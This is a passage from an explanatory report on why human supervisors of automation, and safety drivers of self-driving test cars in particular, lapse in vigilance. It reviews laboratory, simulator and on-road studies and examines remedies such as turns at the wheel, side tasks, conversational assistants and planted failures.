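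The depletion theory explains the effect of reliability here better than complacency does, since poor recommendations take more work to check. But the students had to make a decision about every image rather than wait for silent failures, so they could never lapse into doing nothing. A safety driver who had to approve the car's action at each junction would be in a similar position. Most safety drivers are in the position of the people with the gauges, whose automation acted without their approval.

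Together, the experiments suggest that unreliable automation can wear out people who have to check its every decision, while reliable automation can lead people to leave it alone when they are able to, particularly if something else needs their attention.

### How well does the finding hold up?

Other experiments have reproduced the effect of constant reliability. Prinzel describes one from 1997 in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the middle of the screen. People still missed more failures when reliability was constant, so the gauges' original position in the corner cannot alone explain the effect. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* reports the same result for 24 people who were not pilots, but the number of participants and the three tasks match those of the 1992 report, so the two may use the same data.

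In Prinzel's own experiment, constant reliability impaired failure detection only among people with low self-efficacy, meaning little confidence in their own ability to do the task. Thirty people, most with some flying experience, supervised the gauges under constant or changing reliability. Prinzel scored how well they distinguished failures from normal movement on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The average was 0.86 with changing reliability and 0.77 with constant reliability, but confident people did about equally well under both conditions. Confident and less confident people had performed equally on an ordinary vigilance task beforehand, so the confident ones were not simply better at watching.

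Confidence had a drawback when the work became harder. Participants could then hand the joystick task to the computer, but none of the confident people did. Of the others, 87 percent did, and that group then monitored the gauges better. Prinzel also found no significant change over the four sessions, although Parasuraman and colleagues had seen the gap widen with time. Each confidence group had only 15 people, so neither finding is strong enough to guide a company's choice of drivers.

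People may stop monitoring reliable automation because it makes their minds wander. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested this with 16 volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, who supervised automation of varying reliability. The researchers expected more mind-wandering at higher reliability, but found that the two were independent. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result fits the 1993 finding, in which attention seems to have gone to the joystick and the fuel tanks rather than to daydreams.

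Most participants in this research were students or other newcomers who had used the equipment for a few hours. Human-factors researchers call the wider pattern, in which automation helps in normal conditions but makes the rare failure worse, the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. They still disagree about whether it applies to professionals. One team did not find it among qualified operators in realistic simulators, and a defender of the effect attributes that result to weaknesses in the team's methods.

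*Understanding Is Key*, a field study of rail signallers using automation in normal operation, only partly reproduced the laboratory findings, which is another reason for caution. Signallers who intervened often differed from those who seldom did more in how well they understood the automation than in how reliable they thought it was. Those who understood it better, and had more faith in it, were more content to leave it unmonitored. This could be complacency, or it could be competent behaviour from people who have learned when the automation needs watching.

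### Is it wrong to look away?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this whole line of research in 2000. Complacent people look less often than they should, but the experiments had counted missed failures without establishing how often people should look. Someone who divides attention perfectly among three tasks will sometimes be looking at the fuel tanks when a gauge fails. If a system seldom fails, looking at it seldom may be the best policy. The manual NASA used to classify pilots' incident reports defined complacency as resting on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Whether the assumption is unjustified depends on how often the system fails and what else the pilot has to do.

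John Senders, who studied how people read instrument panels, had already proposed a standard for how often to look, based on a theorem from communications engineering. A signal's bandwidth, W, is the highest frequency at which it varies, in cycles per second (hertz). Somebody who samples the signal 2W times a second, or twice per cycle of its fastest movement, can reconstruct it completely. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.05 hertz takes at least 20 seconds to swing out and back, so it needs a look every 10 seconds. A pointer that moves twice as fast needs one every 5 seconds.

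In Senders's experiments, people looked more often at faster dials, roughly as the rule predicts. A recent replication with six dials produced similar results but also found that people do not look at regular intervals. How likely they were to look at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed, and on where the dial was on the panel. People can therefore do better than a fixed schedule when a failure gives some warning, as when a car drifts slowly towards the kerb. But a car that has not registered a cyclist may give no warning, and at 25 miles an hour it covers about 110 metres in the 10 seconds between looks.

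*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* looked for the best looking strategy in published data from a flight simulation. It assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks and calculated which had the lowest. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation had used a strategy with a higher penalty, so their poor monitoring was a real shortcoming. But their strategy became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as their experience of good automation grew. The analysis therefore supports Moray and Inagaki's doubts about the word "complacency" more than it supports their suggestion that the participants might have been looking as often as they should.

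### When does a look pay?

A simple model shows how rarely a system must fail before watching it stops being worthwhile. The model and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose each look demands an amount *c* of effort and tedium from the supervisor, and a missed failure does an amount *L* of harm, measured on the same scale. Failures occur at random at an average rate of *λ* per second, and the supervisor has *T* seconds to catch each one before it does harm.

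A supervisor who looks every *T* seconds catches every failure and pays *c*/*T* per second for doing so. One who never looks pays nothing for looking but loses *λL* per second on average. Watching is cheaper when *c*/*T* is less than *λL*, which is the same as saying that

*λ* > *c*/(*LT*).

If a look carries a penalty of 1 unit, a missed failure carries a penalty of 100,000, and the supervisor has 2 seconds to catch a failure, the threshold for watching is one failure in 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours. The supervisor should watch all the time if the car fails more often than that, and not at all if it fails less often.

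Looking occasionally is never the best choice in this model. A supervisor who looks every *S* seconds, where *S* is longer than *T*, catches a fraction *T*/*S* of the failures. The total loss per second from looks and missed failures is *λL* + (*c* − *λLT*)/*S*. If *c* is less than *λLT*, each look prevents more loss than it adds, so it is best to look every *T* seconds. If *c* is greater, it is best not to look at all. Real supervisors do not switch so abruptly, partly because looking takes more effort when they are tired. But the model shows how a small improvement in a car could greatly change a reasonable person's behaviour.

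The same inequality can be applied to the 1992 experiment, where people had 10 seconds to catch each failure. With two failures every ten minutes, constant watching is worthwhile if a miss feels worse than 30 looks at the gauges, and with seven failures, if it feels worse than about nine. Anyone for whom a miss felt as bad as nine to 30 looks should have watched the unreliable automation and ignored the reliable one, yet the two groups with constant reliability did equally badly. The researchers had told people to concentrate on the other tasks, so perhaps nearly everybody minded a miss less than nine looks. That wouldn't explain why the people with changing reliability, who should then have ignored the gauges too, caught more than 80 percent of the failures.

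Moray and Inagaki's position can still hold if a look is more useful when reliability changes. A look may reveal a failure, and it also helps the supervisor find out whether the automation is in a good or a bad period. There is less to find out when reliability is constant. On this account, the participants with changing reliability looked more because they had more to learn, which is close to Langer's idea expressed as a calculation. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations because Parasuraman and colleagues recorded key presses, not where people looked.

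### Whose loss counts?

The model assumes that the supervisor feels the full consequences of a missed failure, but a safety driver may not. Most of the harm from a collision falls on the person the car hits, and a driver who has seen only harmless mistakes may find a fatal one hard to imagine. The tedium of each check, however, falls entirely on the driver. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also seem to have weighed the effort and the stakes as they felt them. They checked an agent's work less when little was at stake, when time was short, or when the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently.

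The table keeps *c* at 1 and *T* at 2 seconds and changes only the cost of a missed failure.

| Cost of a missed failure, in looks | Watching pays if failures come at least once every | Distance driven in that time at 25 miles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 minutes | 14 miles |
| 10,000 | 5.6 hours | 140 miles |
| 100,000 | 56 hours | 1,400 miles |
| 1,000,000 | 23 days of continuous driving | 14,000 miles |

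Suppose the public would rate the harm from a missed failure at 100,000 and the driver rates it at only 1,000. If the car fails less than once in 33 minutes but more than once in 56 hours, the driver is better off not watching, but the public is better off if the driver keeps watching. The former Tempe operator, who could go an hour or two without a takeover, would have been in this range if every takeover had prevented serious harm. Most takeovers do not, so dangerous failures were probably rarer and the operator's incentive to watch even weaker.

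Moray and Inagaki may therefore be right that it can be rational for a supervisor to look away, even though the public has good reason to object. To keep such a supervisor watching, an employer would have to make watching less tedious, make missed failures matter more to the supervisor, or add artificial failures so that failures occur more often.

For some machines, even the public would gain little from a human watcher. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours. If a watcher had 2 seconds to react, catching each failure would require a look every 2 seconds, or 18 billion looks per failure. Constant watching would be worthwhile only if the harm from a missed failure outweighed the effort of all those looks.

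A test car is different because nobody yet knows its failure rate, and finding out is one purpose of the test. A driver can't judge that rate well from experience. If dangerous failures come once every 56 hours on average, a driver still has a 37 percent chance of getting through 56 hours without one. The driver would need about 166 hours without a failure, or roughly four working weeks, to be 95 percent confident that dangerous failures are rarer than that. The driver would also have to be sure of having noticed every failure, which is hard for someone who has begun to look away.

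## Does the same thing happen to drivers supervising automated cars?

Drivers supervising automated cars also have lapses, although the risk of being hurt in a moving car should make them watch more carefully than people in a laboratory, who lose nothing by missing a gauge. Researchers have found these lapses in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads, but disagree about how serious they are in ordinary traffic. On the test track, some drivers saw the danger but left the car to deal with it.

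### Forty minutes in a simulator

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether the vigilance decrement occurs in drivers supervising a simulated car that steers and keeps its speed by itself. According to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 22 young adults supervised the car for 40 minutes. They passed cars waiting at junctions and pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever one had stopped in a dangerous position, a hazard the automation could not detect.

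By the end of the drive, the participants detected 30 percent fewer of the dangerous cars than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly. Greenlee told KTTZ, a Texas radio station, that people in these experiments start by detecting about 80 or 90 percent of hazards. A driver who began at that level and got 30 percent worse would miss between a third and half of them by the end. The participants also found the task stressful and had trouble staying engaged.

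This simulated road has a lot in common with Mackworth's clock. In a 2019 follow-up on monitoring demands, which used nearly the same procedure, the car travelled through fog and each waiting car was visible for only a third of a second. Another appeared every two or four seconds, and about one in 19 stuck out 15 inches into the lane. A driver on a real road would usually see such a car for several seconds and would have fewer to judge. The experiments are good evidence that the decrement also affects people looking at a road, but they probably exaggerate how many hazards a driver would miss.

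Manual driving is tiring too, so a fair test has to compare it with automated driving. The same team later did this, and the paper's title states the result: *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024). *Mind the road*, a simulator study that also recorded drivers' brain activity, found a much smaller difference. Overall, drivers' response times to hazards did not depend on how long they had been driving or whether the car was automated, but responses did slow slightly over the drive only when the car was automated.

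It is also unclear why drivers get worse. Greenlee's team points to the high workload that participants report, which the depletion theory predicts. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, blame monotony and having very little to do. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* offers some support for both views. Drivers' brain responses suggested that their attention dropped soon after the automation took over, when they were unlikely to be worn out, and dropped again after a long drive, whether or not the car was automated. The early drop fits Young and Stanton's shrinking-capacity theory.

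Supervising may also reveal tiredness that driving had been hiding. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared participants' results on a five-minute reaction test after supervising a self-driving car and after driving manually. In one group, reactions were about 22 milliseconds slower after supervising. In a smaller group of nine people, they were 16 milliseconds slower, which could have been chance. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels only about 60 centimetres in 22 milliseconds, so the delay matters mainly as a sign that the driver is getting sleepy.

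### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars published three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track in Sweden. All the drivers worked for Volvo, but none was a test driver or helped to develop automation. Each sat at the wheel of a car that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour, following another car at 70 kilometres an hour. The car in front then swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds ahead of the test car.

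In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only a brief instruction to supervise the car, and many did it badly. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, one of them for almost 40 seconds. Another driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Nobody hit anything, because the test car braked by itself in this experiment.

In the other two experiments, with 76 drivers, the researchers removed the automatic braking and tried to make the drivers better supervisors. They gave them more detailed instructions, and the car reminded drivers whenever they looked away for too long. Sixty of the drivers also attended a half-hour class, which warned them that the car would not detect objects on the road. The reminders got drivers to spend more time looking ahead, but 21 of the 76 (28 percent) still hit the obstacle while looking at it. With so few drivers, the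 true share could be anywhere from about 19 to 39 percent.

Holding the wheel did not help either. In the third experiment, the car reminded half of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had no reminder. Seven of the nine who crashed despite the reminders had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision.

In interviews, most of the drivers who had crashed said that they had trusted the car to act or had realised too late that it would not. On a scale from 1 to 7, these drivers rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and the others rated theirs at 3.8. Pipkorn (2022) studied video of the same 76 drives in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, and found that only drivers with high trust crashed. All the drivers but one looked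 surprised, which suggests that they had noticed the obstacle.

The drivers had little time to wait and see whether the car would brake by itself. At 70 kilometres an hour (19.4 metres per second), a car covers 58 metres in three seconds. Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* is its deceleration, so hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 27 metres. The car covers the other 31 metres in 1.6 seconds. If the driver needs one second to recognise the obstacle and reach the brake, then by this rough calculation only about 0.6 seconds remain for waiting. Steering around the obstacle allows a little longer.

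To be ready, a supervisor must therefore not only be alert but also expect that the car may do nothing, and know whose job it is to act. More stimulation could have helped the person who fell asleep in the first experiment, but it probably would not have helped someone who was already staring at a rubbish bag and waiting for the car to brake. An employer can even encourage this kind of waiting, as one of the Chinese companies in Chu and colleagues' interviews did.

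The crash rate may be higher than it would be in traffic. The obstacles were harmless, a second driver was on board as a backup, and two of the five people who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would. But everyone knew they were in a study and had researchers in the car with them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

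In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), participants did visual tasks of various lengths, then saw a road scene and pressed a button if it contained a hazard. How long they had looked away made no difference to how many imminent hazards they detected or how quickly. The researchers concluded that a hazard straight ahead captures attention automatically, an example of stimulus-driven attention. This finding seems more reassuring than the Volvo results but is compatible with them, because the button task only required participants to notice a hazard, whereas the Volvo drivers also had to decide that the car would not deal with it.

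### When the car asks for help

Pipkorn's later experiments used the same obstacle but changed what people were doing before it appeared. Some drove with adaptive cruise control, which kept their distance from the car ahead while they steered. Others rode in an apparently automated car, where they had no responsibility for the driving and could do something else. The car signalled them to take over either 9 or 18 seconds before it would have reached the obstacle. Until then, a person on the back seat drove it with a hidden steering wheel and pedals.

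Nobody crashed with either cruise control or the takeover request. Ordinary drivers using cruise control were already steering and could avoid the obstacle, so the earlier crashes were not simply the result of an impossible test. More surprisingly, people who were allowed to ignore the road until the takeover request did better than people who had spent half an hour supervising. The first group had several seconds to prepare, and once they had switched the automation off, they could have no doubt that they were driving.

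When automation fails silently, the driver gets no request to take control, and even drivers who get one do not become attentive immediately. Pipkorn also tested 30 people on public roads, giving each four requests during an hour's drive. They always switched the automation off within 10 seconds, but for up to 15 seconds after the request they looked at the road less than in manual driving. Most first looked down at the instruments, and a few took control before looking ahead at all.

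Pipkorn argues that driving simulators have made the effects of automation look worse than they are. Simulated danger does not feel very dangerous, and a simulator may not reproduce the movements a driver feels in a real car. In many simulator studies, the request to take over also came at the same moment as the hazard. Drivers then needed time to put down what they were doing and find the wheel. This delay looks like slow thinking in the results, even if they were thinking clearly.

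### Simulator studies from 2026

Recent simulator studies have looked more closely at silent failures. In *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 48 drivers each supervised a simulated car through six of them. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board, and in another, a parked car pulled into the lane. The drivers failed to take over in 14.5 percent of cases. They did worse at night and when something hid the hazard at first. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* also found that people noticed some pedestrians later after dark. (Level 2 is the industry's label for assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.)

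Some of Wang and colleagues' participants had a display that drew boxes around everything the car had detected, so a missing box could alert them to a failure. The boxes made drivers more aware of the situation, but the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they took over. The 14.5 percent is likely optimistic for failures of this kind, because participants had practised on a silent failure beforehand and then met six in a single drive, whereas a safety driver in a good car may go for weeks without one.

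George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared two ways of sharing the steering. In one, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel all the time. In the other, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. The 24 participants reacted faster to silent failures when they shared the steering continuously. As in Pipkorn's result with cruise control, people who already had part of the driving to do responded well. But the drives lasted under two minutes and every automated drive contained a failure, so the experiment is weak evidence about vigilance. A company also couldn't easily use shared steering in a test car, because it needs to find out what the software does without human help.

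In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked where 34 people looked in a driving simulator when they had no other task. During automated driving, they spent about 60 percent more of their time looking at a tablet than when driving manually, and much less looking at the speedometer. The time they spent looking at the road and its surroundings did not differ significantly. The tablet showed what the car expected ahead and how well it could perceive its surroundings, so looking at it may have been a sensible way to supervise.

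Cai and colleagues contrast this with a study by Pipkorn's team, in which people who were free to do other things looked towards the road 41 percent of the time in automated driving and 75 percent in manual driving. The difference between the two studies fits the experiments with gauges, where complacency appeared only when participants had other tasks. It also suggests that keeping phones out of a test car would help more than telling the driver to concentrate.

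### On public roads

Telling drivers to watch the road may not be enough to keep them alert. In 2012 Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, for commuting. The volunteers promised to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. Google later described how one of them, at 65 miles an hour, turned round to search the back seat for a laptop and a phone-charging cable. The company decided that people trusted the technology too quickly and concentrated on cars that would not need a supervisor. It published examples but not the number of volunteers who became distracted, so the trial does not show how common such lapses are.

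Other observations on real roads support this. Biondi and colleagues (2018) describe an evaluation of a Tesla Model S by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who found that the car's apparent reliability led to mind-wandering and late responses to unexpected traffic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, and MIT followed 20 drivers for a month. Those who had a Volvo with assisted steering were more than twice as likely at the end of the month as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or looking at a phone. Because this change happened over weeks, it looks more like complacency than a vigilance decrement.

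The main evidence on the other side is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, published in 2019 by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. They recorded Tesla owners in everyday driving and examined thousands of moments when a driver switched Autopilot off, many of them in difficult situations. The owners used Autopilot for about a third of their miles and still responded in time when it got into trouble. The researchers called this "functional vigilance", meaning that drivers paid enough attention to do the job, including knowing when to use the system.

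The study could easily have overlooked hazards that drivers never noticed and that passed without harm, because it started from moments when a driver had switched Autopilot off. A later MIT study, by Alberto Morando and colleagues in 2021, found that Tesla drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than after they had switched it off. But drivers who look away for longer do not necessarily miss hazards, so the two studies' findings can both be true.

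Fridman and colleagues suggested that their drivers stayed vigilant because Autopilot had frequent problems, which taught them its limits. If so, the best evidence that people can supervise an automated car comes from a car that often needed supervision. The explanation matches what Gerdes said about early cruise control and supports the idea that supervisors of a better system could be less attentive. Unlike the people watching the gauges, who did badly even when failures were frequent, a Tesla owner could see the car drifting out of its lane and learn which roads caused trouble.

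*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, 2024) measured vigilance more directly. People drove four models of car on real roads while responding to a simple signal. Their response times changed over the drive, and the change depended on whether the person or the car was driving. However, responding to the signal is an extra task, which may itself affect how alert drivers are.

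Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on driving vigilance and found little overlap between the tasks that produce the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks that researchers give to drivers. Simulator and road studies also differed greatly in their instructions and surroundings. They concluded that it was still unclear what vigilance means in real driving. Drivers may still show the decrement, but the size of the decline on Mackworth's clock, or in Greenlee's fog, is not a reliable estimate for a person in a test car.

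### Ordinary drivers and safety drivers

Almost all of this research concerns ordinary drivers, and the Volvo experiments excluded test drivers. Safety drivers have advantages over the people in these studies. Supervising is their job, and they can lose it for looking at a phone, as the Tempe operator did. They know the software is unfinished, so they have much more reason to expect trouble than a person testing an assistance feature on the way to work. Some employers also train them at length and watch for signs of tiredness, as Waymo does with its current fatigue programme.

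Safety drivers' working conditions are harder in other ways. Uber's operators supervised for whole shifts, whereas Greenlee's participants did so for 40 minutes. Tesla owners can switch Autopilot off when they feel tired or don't like the look of a junction, and Fridman and colleagues counted that choice as part of functional vigilance. A safety driver has to keep the automation on wherever the company wants to test it. To judge by Bailey and Scerbo's experiments, experience doesn't necessarily protect safety drivers from lapses in attention either.

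Training should help most if it changes what safety drivers expect the car to do. Volvo's half-hour class, in which drivers only heard about the car's limits and watched videos of them, was not enough to do this. Taking over from a failing car hundreds of times teaches those limits more convincingly, but it may prepare safety drivers only for the failures they have already met. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the rubbish bag, and six of the 16 drivers did not steer it back. The drift gave all of them a chance to see that the car could make a serious mistake, but five still hit the bag.

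## Does giving the supervisor more to do help?

The third step of the staffing argument is that a busy task can replace the missing events, but a job can be busy in several ways. There may be more on the road to look at. The driver may drive manually for part of the shift, or have a side task unrelated to the road, such as answering quiz questions. The employer may also add planted failures, artificial faults or targets that keep supervisors attentive and test them. The 1993 gauge experiments are a reason for caution, since people missed more failures only when they had several tasks at once. But those tasks were continuous and visual, unlike some of the things a driver might do.

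### A busier scene

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's foggy-road experiment (2019), summarised in Rice University's *Warning* (2019), directly tested whether a busier scene helps. Half of the 60 participants met a stopped car every two seconds and the other half every four. The cars either alternated between the left and right sides of the road or appeared on a random side.

Drivers caught a larger share of the dangerous cars when cars came less often, and also when the drivers knew which side to watch. The proportion of dangerous cars was the same at both rates, so the busier road had a hazard about every 38 seconds instead of every 75. Having more hazards to catch did not make up for having more cars to inspect. The benefit of knowing where to look fits Gerdes's account of early cruise control and its predictable failures.

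It is less clear that a busy road makes attention fade faster. Detection fell by 20 percent over the drive when cars came quickly and unpredictably, and by 6 percent when they came slowly and predictably. With only 15 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Drivers rated their workload about equally high in every condition, so they may not notice when a scene has become too much for them.

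Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone had asked a similar question for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (1977), when air traffic controllers seemed likely to become monitors of automated radar. Forty-eight male students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. A third of them saw 4 aircraft, a third saw 8 and a third saw 16. Ten times in each half hour, one aircraft's altitude changed to 999. The researchers had told the students that this meant a malfunction the computer had not detected (a silent failure) and that they should press a button immediately.

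Only the students with 16 aircraft got slower over the two hours. They took 7.6 seconds on average to respond, compared with 3.7 seconds for those with 8 aircraft and 2.5 seconds for those with 4. Their quickest responses stayed about the same while their slowest became slower, which suggests occasional lapses more than a general slowing down. Of 1,920 signals, only one went unnoticed for the full minute it was on the screen. Drivers rarely have a minute to respond to a hazard on the road, as the students did in the radar task. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers about 57 metres in 5.1 seconds, the difference between the average response times with 16 aircraft and with 4.

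Two hours of watching the quietest screen, which showed four aircraft, produced no measurable decline, although having so little to look at should have made this the most monotonous task. Heart rate and skin conductance, both measures of arousal, fell during the session, and the number of aircraft made no significant difference to either.

Thackray and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that varied both how often signals came and how much there was to watch. Response times rose most when the display was fullest and signals were rarest, from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes. A safety driver faces a similar situation in a very reliable car in a crowded city centre, with a lot to watch and hardly anything to correct.

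None of these displays was a real street, and Greenlee's team noted that bends, dense traffic or scenery might have given different results. Most of the Chinese safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed felt they paid more attention when supervising in busy traffic than when driving themselves. They may have been trying harder, but the experiments suggest that people miss more on a crowded street than on a quiet one even when they try harder. A company that sends its test cars downtown to keep drivers awake would be making their job harder.

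### Turns at the wheel

There is better evidence for having the supervisor take back the automated task for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this with the same mix of tasks as the gauge experiments. People supervised an automated engine display as part of that mix over three half-hour sessions. For the first 40 minutes, every group caught few of the automation's failures.

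The researchers then gave the engine task back to some of the participants for ten minutes. In the "model-based" version, everyone in the group took it over in the middle of the second session. In the "performance-based" version, people took it over only if their monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. Control groups left the task to the automation throughout. Once the automation had the task again, both groups that had taken a turn caught significantly more failures than before. The gain held in the periods that followed, but the experiment had only 40 minutes left, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted.

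It is unclear why a turn at the controls should help. People who do a task by hand see what its faults look like and have to deal with every one themselves. They also stop monitoring for ten minutes, and a rest might have helped as much. The control groups had neither a rest nor a change of task, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The difference matters to employers because a rest is simpler to arrange, although a driver who takes the wheel can keep the car moving.

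Timing seems to matter as well. In *Adaptive Aiding and Adaptive Task Allocation Enhance Human-Machine Interaction*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn had 24 pilots fly a one-hour simulation that was demanding at the beginning and end and quiet in the middle. One group took over the engine display for ten minutes in the quiet phase and had help with the steering in the demanding phases. These pilots caught more failures than a control group, including in the last 20 minutes, when the automation was monitoring the engines again. Another group took over the engine display when they were already busy and had help with the steering when they weren't. They did no better than pilots who had neither.

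The successful group's advantage in the last 20 minutes may not have come from their earlier turn, because they had help with the steering during those minutes, which left them more attention for the engines. With eight pilots in each group, the experiment supports giving people work when they have little to do, but it provides little evidence about how long the benefit lasts.

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019), a survey of possible remedies, describes a 1995 experiment in which manual and automated control alternated every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles, but they had to work harder and tended to favour one task over the others. The researchers concluded that very short cycles are disruptive. In a 2014 driving-simulator study, drivers controlled the car better when it handed over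 control at fixed intervals than when it did so because they had been looking away from the road. Handing over control to inattentive drivers targets those who need it, but it also gives them the car when they are least ready.

A test fleet could easily copy the 1996 schedule. Ten minutes of manual driving in every 90 minutes would take up a little under an hour of an eight-hour shift. The performance-based version is harder to copy because somebody has to score the driver's monitoring, and there is little to score when the car seldom fails.

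### Something else to do

*Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a review of driver inattention which found that people take up other tasks once a car is driving itself, both in simulators and on real roads, partly because supervising is boring. An employer may therefore have more control over which side task a driver does than over whether the driver does one.

The most relevant experiment is by Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*. They told 117 students that they were helping to train an automated vehicle and showed them a 45-minute video of the road from inside the vehicle. An oncoming car appeared every two seconds, and the students had to press a key whenever they saw one cross the centre line, which 68 of the 1,350 cars did. A third of the students did only this. Another group also heard eight very easy general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The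 remaining students heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55. Both of these groups answered yes or no aloud.

The students who were asked general-knowledge questions missed 2 percent of the hazards, while the other two groups each missed about 5.5 percent. That is one or two misses per drive instead of nearly four. The questions did not increase false alarms, but they did not keep responses from slowing either. Average response times rose from about 1.03 to 1.11 seconds over the drive, with no significant difference among the three groups.

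Most theories of vigilance have trouble explaining this result. If low arousal were the whole problem, questions about the road should have helped too, and if drivers were only running out of mental resources, the quiz should have made them less vigilant. Mishler and Chen conclude that both disengagement and depletion play a part. In their view, any question re-engages the driver, but a question about the road also makes the driver look for the answer, which uses the vision needed to spot hazards, so the two effects cancel out.

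The explanation is plausible but incomplete. No question coincided with a hazard, so the students cannot have missed a car because they were reading a sign at that moment. But the signs were all on the right and the dangerous cars came from the opposite lane, so students who had learned to expect questions about signs may have kept checking the right-hand side between questions. If so, the questions directed their attention to the wrong part of the road, and questions about oncoming traffic might have worked. It is also surprising that eight questions, each lasting a few seconds, had such a large effect over 45 minutes. The finding needs to be repeated with people who can take control of a car.

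Earlier studies suggest why only some side tasks help. The helpful ones were mostly brief and occasional, while the harmful ones tended to continue throughout the watch and load the memory. Mishler and Chen list several that helped. Truck drivers in a simulator drove better when they had a short voice task every 15 minutes, and general-knowledge questions and a word-association game also helped people on long, dull drives. In air traffic control, clicking on each aircraft as it entered the airspace prevented the decrement entirely. But Helton and Russell found that people who had to hold words or positions in memory while they watched for a target showed a steeper decline, and an analysis that combined many studies found that using a phone at the wheel impaired hazard detection and led to more collisions.

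Most of the results that show a benefit come from people who were steering by hand, and better lane-keeping doesn't show that a supervisor would notice when an automated car has failed to detect someone. Studies of drowsiness raise a similar doubt. In one from 2015, people who read or watched videos in an automated car looked less drowsy than people who only supervised it, but they weren't watching the road and had 20 seconds' notice before they had to drive.

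Talking to a machine is the newest version of the idea. Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, tested a voice assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model in a real automated car on a closed track in Australia. Forty people each rode repeated laps for 50 minutes with a trained safety driver beside them. Towards the end, the assistant talked to 25 of them for two minutes. It asked how alert they felt, what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife, and it was instructed to stop if it became a distraction. The other 15 had no conversation during the drive.

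The researchers concluded that the assistant helped people stay vigilant. They based this on participants' ratings of their own sleepiness, video and interviews, so the trial does not show whether anyone would have caught more failures. People may well report feeling livelier just after a chat. The conversation also happened only once, near the end, and a safety driver would need something that kept working with repeated use.

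Cockram and colleagues describe one earlier study that came closer to measuring safety. A voice agent gave drivers hazard alerts, reminders and small talk every three minutes during a half-hour automated drive. The drivers were less sleepy than those without the agent, and a follow-up reported that they were 39 percent more likely to take over successfully. But both systems were meant for cars that ask the driver to take over. An alert driver will respond sooner to a request, but to notice a failure the car doesn't announce, the driver must also have been looking in the right place.

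Supervisors can sometimes perform well despite being distracted often. In 2013 Mary Cummings and colleagues published a four-hour experiment in which people supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles that needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but the runner-up, who scored only 1 percent lower, was distracted for nearly a third of it. The runner-up did well by returning to the task at regular intervals. Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

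That strategy depends on having time to return to the task. Someone who checks a map of drones every minute or so can usually still help in time. But when a car fails to detect a cyclist, the driver may have two seconds to react. If the driver is distracted a third of the time, at moments unrelated to the danger, they will be looking elsewhere during about a third of such failures.

### Planted failures

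Airport security has long added artificial events to a quiet job. Real bombs are so rare that a screener might go a whole career without finding one, so software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn immediately that a picture was artificial, whether they report it or miss it.

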